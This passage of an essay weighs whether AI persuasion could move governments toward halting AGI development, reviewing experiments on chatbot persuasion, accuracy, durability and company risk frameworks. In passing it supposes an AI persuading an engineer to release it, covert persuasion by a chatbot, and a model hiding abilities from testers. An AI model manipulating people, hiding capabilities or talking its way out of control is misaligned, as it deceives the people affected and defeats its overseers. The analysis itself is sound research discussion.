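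This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to change entrenched beliefs about AGI. But the AI had an easy case to argue, because most of the theories were false and people had already collected detailed evidence against them. Nobody has that kind of evidence about what a future AGI will do.

Elections are a harder test because neither side can simply correct the other's mistakes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them and had a larger effect on opponents. Experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections had similar results.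 Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality. Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (2025) reports that chatbots often do better than television advertisements.

### Where the persuasive power comes from

If persuasion improved only as AI became more capable in general, an AI good enough to change a government's policy would probably be dangerous in other ways too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether persuasion depends only on general capability, using 19 models and 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain, who rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. They measured the effect of a conversation as the difference in agreement, in points, between people the AI tried to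 persuade and a control group.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points. The average effect was about nine points, so at that rate a model would need about 25 more tenfold increases to reach 50. Extending the trend that far is unreliable, but it gives little reason to expect that size alone would make a model irresistibly persuasive.

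Later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Meta model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

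Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model information about the listener helped much less, adding at most one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

Contests between AI and people made the importance of information clearer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes, but AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would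 have said in their place, but still lost by about four points.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. The debaters typed about 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters.

These results bear on the dilemma about weak systems, because the AIs persuaded people better than expert humans did by supplying more information, with little sign that they needed a superhuman understanding of people. The small Meta model also shows that developers can improve persuasion without improving everything else. But the advantage might be much smaller with a minister, whose staff have weeks to collect and read the information an AI can supply in a few seconds.

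General ability may still matter more than these results suggest, because computing power is only a rough measure of it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Anthropic's models tended to be more persuasive than those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. This comparison can't separate the effect of a model's general ability from the effect of how its maker trained it.

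### From opinions to actions

A halt requires people to act, and changing what they think may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second.

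The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The most effective strategy for getting signatures let the AI combine all the others, which included helping people plan when they would act and appealing to their emotions. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it gained signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

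So an AI might do more for a halt by getting sympathetic officials to act than by converting hostile ones. Many people at AI companies already accept the danger but continue their work. But stopping would require them to give up much more than adding a signature does, since signing takes a minute and requires no sacrifice.

### When nobody has to listen

In most of these experiments, researchers paid participants to hold a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.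 Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued with them about the same policy.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would change the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

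The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of its targets. When it did, the mention was short. Some people's habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to bring it up as others' did, but those people changed their minds no more than the rest. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to promote a halt would therefore probably achieve little. Openly arguing for one looks more effective, but only with people who agree to listen, and leaders choose whom they meet. Basic income was the topic closest to AI policy in these experiments, because some AI developers see it as an answer to unemployment caused by AI. None of the experiments has a separate reported result for opinions about AGI or a halt.

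Any government would want to know who was behind an AI that argued for a halt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that a chatbot is less persuasive if people know it is meant to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short general warning also helps people resist. Neither makes people immune, since the AI in the *Nature* study persuaded voters who knew it would try to.

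### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained about 22 claims, and six or seven of them (30%) were inaccurate.

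The false claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims quickly. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But listeners rarely noticed errors. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought the persuader had lied.

An honest AI may lose little persuasive power if its case is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. With no rule about accuracy, it raised belief by about 12 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by about 13 when arguing against. When told to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by fewer than five.

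The case for a halt rests partly on facts, such as what a model did in a test, and partly on a forecast that AGI will destroy humanity, which can't be fact-checked. An AI instructed to be accurate might therefore have to present the most important step in the argument as uncertain. The instruction would still be wise, because a minister's staff would check the claims more carefully than a volunteer does, and six false ones could discredit the rest.

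### How long the effects last

Changes in opinion about conspiracy theories lasted much better than changes in opinion about policy. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to an AI or a human expert five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect had disappeared.

| Study | What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Effect that remained |
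|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Views of social media | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on British policies | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

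The difference may exist because someone who learns that a piece of evidence was false has no reason to believe it again, whereas people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy. Belief that AGI is dangerous could follow either pattern. People might remember a documented failure the way they remember a corrected fact, but support for a costly halt looks more like an opinion about policy.

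Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading. The hidden campaign's effect did not clearly grow over its eight weeks, but its messages were short and rare, so it was a poor test of regular, open discussion.

### Minds changed back

A halt would have powerful opponents, who could also use AI. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment on conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, conversations with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points. A second AI conversation then corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost six points below where it had started. In a later experiment with the standard GPT-4o, one participant was initially 49% confident that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. This participant's confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after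 the second.

The second AI had some unusual advantages. It had the last word, most of the theories were false, and the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them. In a dispute about a halt, both sides would have respectable arguments and would keep talking. The *Nature* study used chatbots that argued for rival candidates, but each voter talked to only one. Neither study tested what happens when two AIs try to persuade the same person at the same time.

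Even so, if someone uses AI to win over a minister, somebody else will probably try to win the minister back. The companies that build the most persuasive models would also lose most from a halt. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. When Costello and colleagues tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, it refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. A company could also train a model to refuse to argue for other causes.

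Persuasion that fades or can be reversed has to produce something more durable while it lasts. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators favour a halt and an AI wins over 13 more. If those 13 change back as fast as the effect faded in Britain, only two will still be convinced after about ten months. The halt would pass with 58 votes if the vote were held immediately, but would fail with 47 ten months later.

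Once the halt is law, the other 11 can still lose their conviction, but opponents have to organise a repeal, and some legislators who would no longer vote for the halt won't bother to vote against it. By then inspectors have jobs and companies have made other plans. The conditions for leaving MIRI's draft treaty would make reversal even slower.

The measured effects fade within months, but treaties often take years to negotiate. A single persuasion campaign could perhaps get a national law passed or start negotiations. To complete a treaty, supporters would have to keep renewing the effect or secure each stage before the effect wore off.

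### From volunteers to governments

In all of these experiments, AI persuaded members of the public, mostly paid volunteers recruited online. Any experts who took part were persuaders. The results therefore don't directly measure how AI would affect a president, a diplomat or the head of an AI company.

Limited evidence suggests that such people would be harder to persuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a smaller effect on people who considered the conspiracy theory important to their worldview, though even the most committed changed their views somewhat. In the contest with human experts, the AI's advantage was smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue. Officials who work on AI have firm views and know the subject well, and their careers often depend on both.

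Average effects are also the wrong measure for a treaty, because a halt needs particular governments to agree, whereas a change of a few points across a population can decide an election. Among volunteers who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. If the leaders of the United States and China were as persuadable as those volunteers, and decided independently, the chance of persuading both would be 0.48², or 23%. For five governments it would be 0.48⁵, or under 3%.

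Even those figures overstate how easily an AI could persuade a president to halt AGI development. A volunteer loses nothing by changing sides, while a president who agrees to a halt gives up wealth and military power and has to trust a rival to do the same. The president also has advisers who can spend the next month finding faults in the AI's case. Most importantly, the volunteers only reported their opinions, and the petition experiments found no correlation between changes in opinion and changes in behaviour.

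However, an AI trying to secure a treaty wouldn't be limited to one fourteen-minute chat. It could work with an official's staff for months, produce new evidence and help to design inspections. The experiments didn't test any of this, so they leave open whether AI could persuade governments.

### How AI companies classify the risk

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four dangers to measure in the company's models. The highest level, "critical", described an AI that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. A government that wanted AGI would probably see giving it up as against its interest. An AI that could reliably persuade such governments to do so by argument alone might therefore have reached the critical level.

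In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, including by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating people who misuse them. Under those rules, a group that used ChatGPT to lobby governments for a halt could lose its account. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that are immediate or impossible to undo. Changes of opinion that fade within months don't obviously fit that description, but if an AI persuaded an engineer to release it, the engineer might not get a chance to reconsider.

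Others moved in the opposite direction. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework for models that could be misused to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. These policies treat persuasion mainly as something to prevent and include no test for whether an AI could safely be used to persuade a government.

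### What would count as evidence

A more informative experiment would study people who make public decisions. Researchers could take a minor treaty that several legislatures are due to consider and offer AI briefings to a random half of the relevant committees. The other committees would get the same number of hours with human analysts. Opponents of the treaty would have access to an equally good AI. The researchers would record votes instead of opinions, and check a year later whether the legislators had tried to reverse those votes.

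The same AI would have to be demonstrably weak. If it could also break into computers or copy itself to other machines, its success would not show that a passively safe system could succeed too. Testers would also have to show that it was not hiding such abilities.

Negotiation would be easier to study than persuasion. Retired diplomats could bargain over inspections in a simulation with real money at stake, and each side could have secret limits on what it may accept. If teams with an AI mediator regularly found agreements that teams with an experienced human mediator missed, a weak AI would have helped people reach agreements that human mediators had not.

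Success on a minor treaty or in a simulation would be only limited evidence that AI could help governments agree on AGI, where they have far more to lose. A real arms control agreement that had been stalled for years would be stronger evidence, if negotiators on both sides credited an AI with the clause that let them sign.
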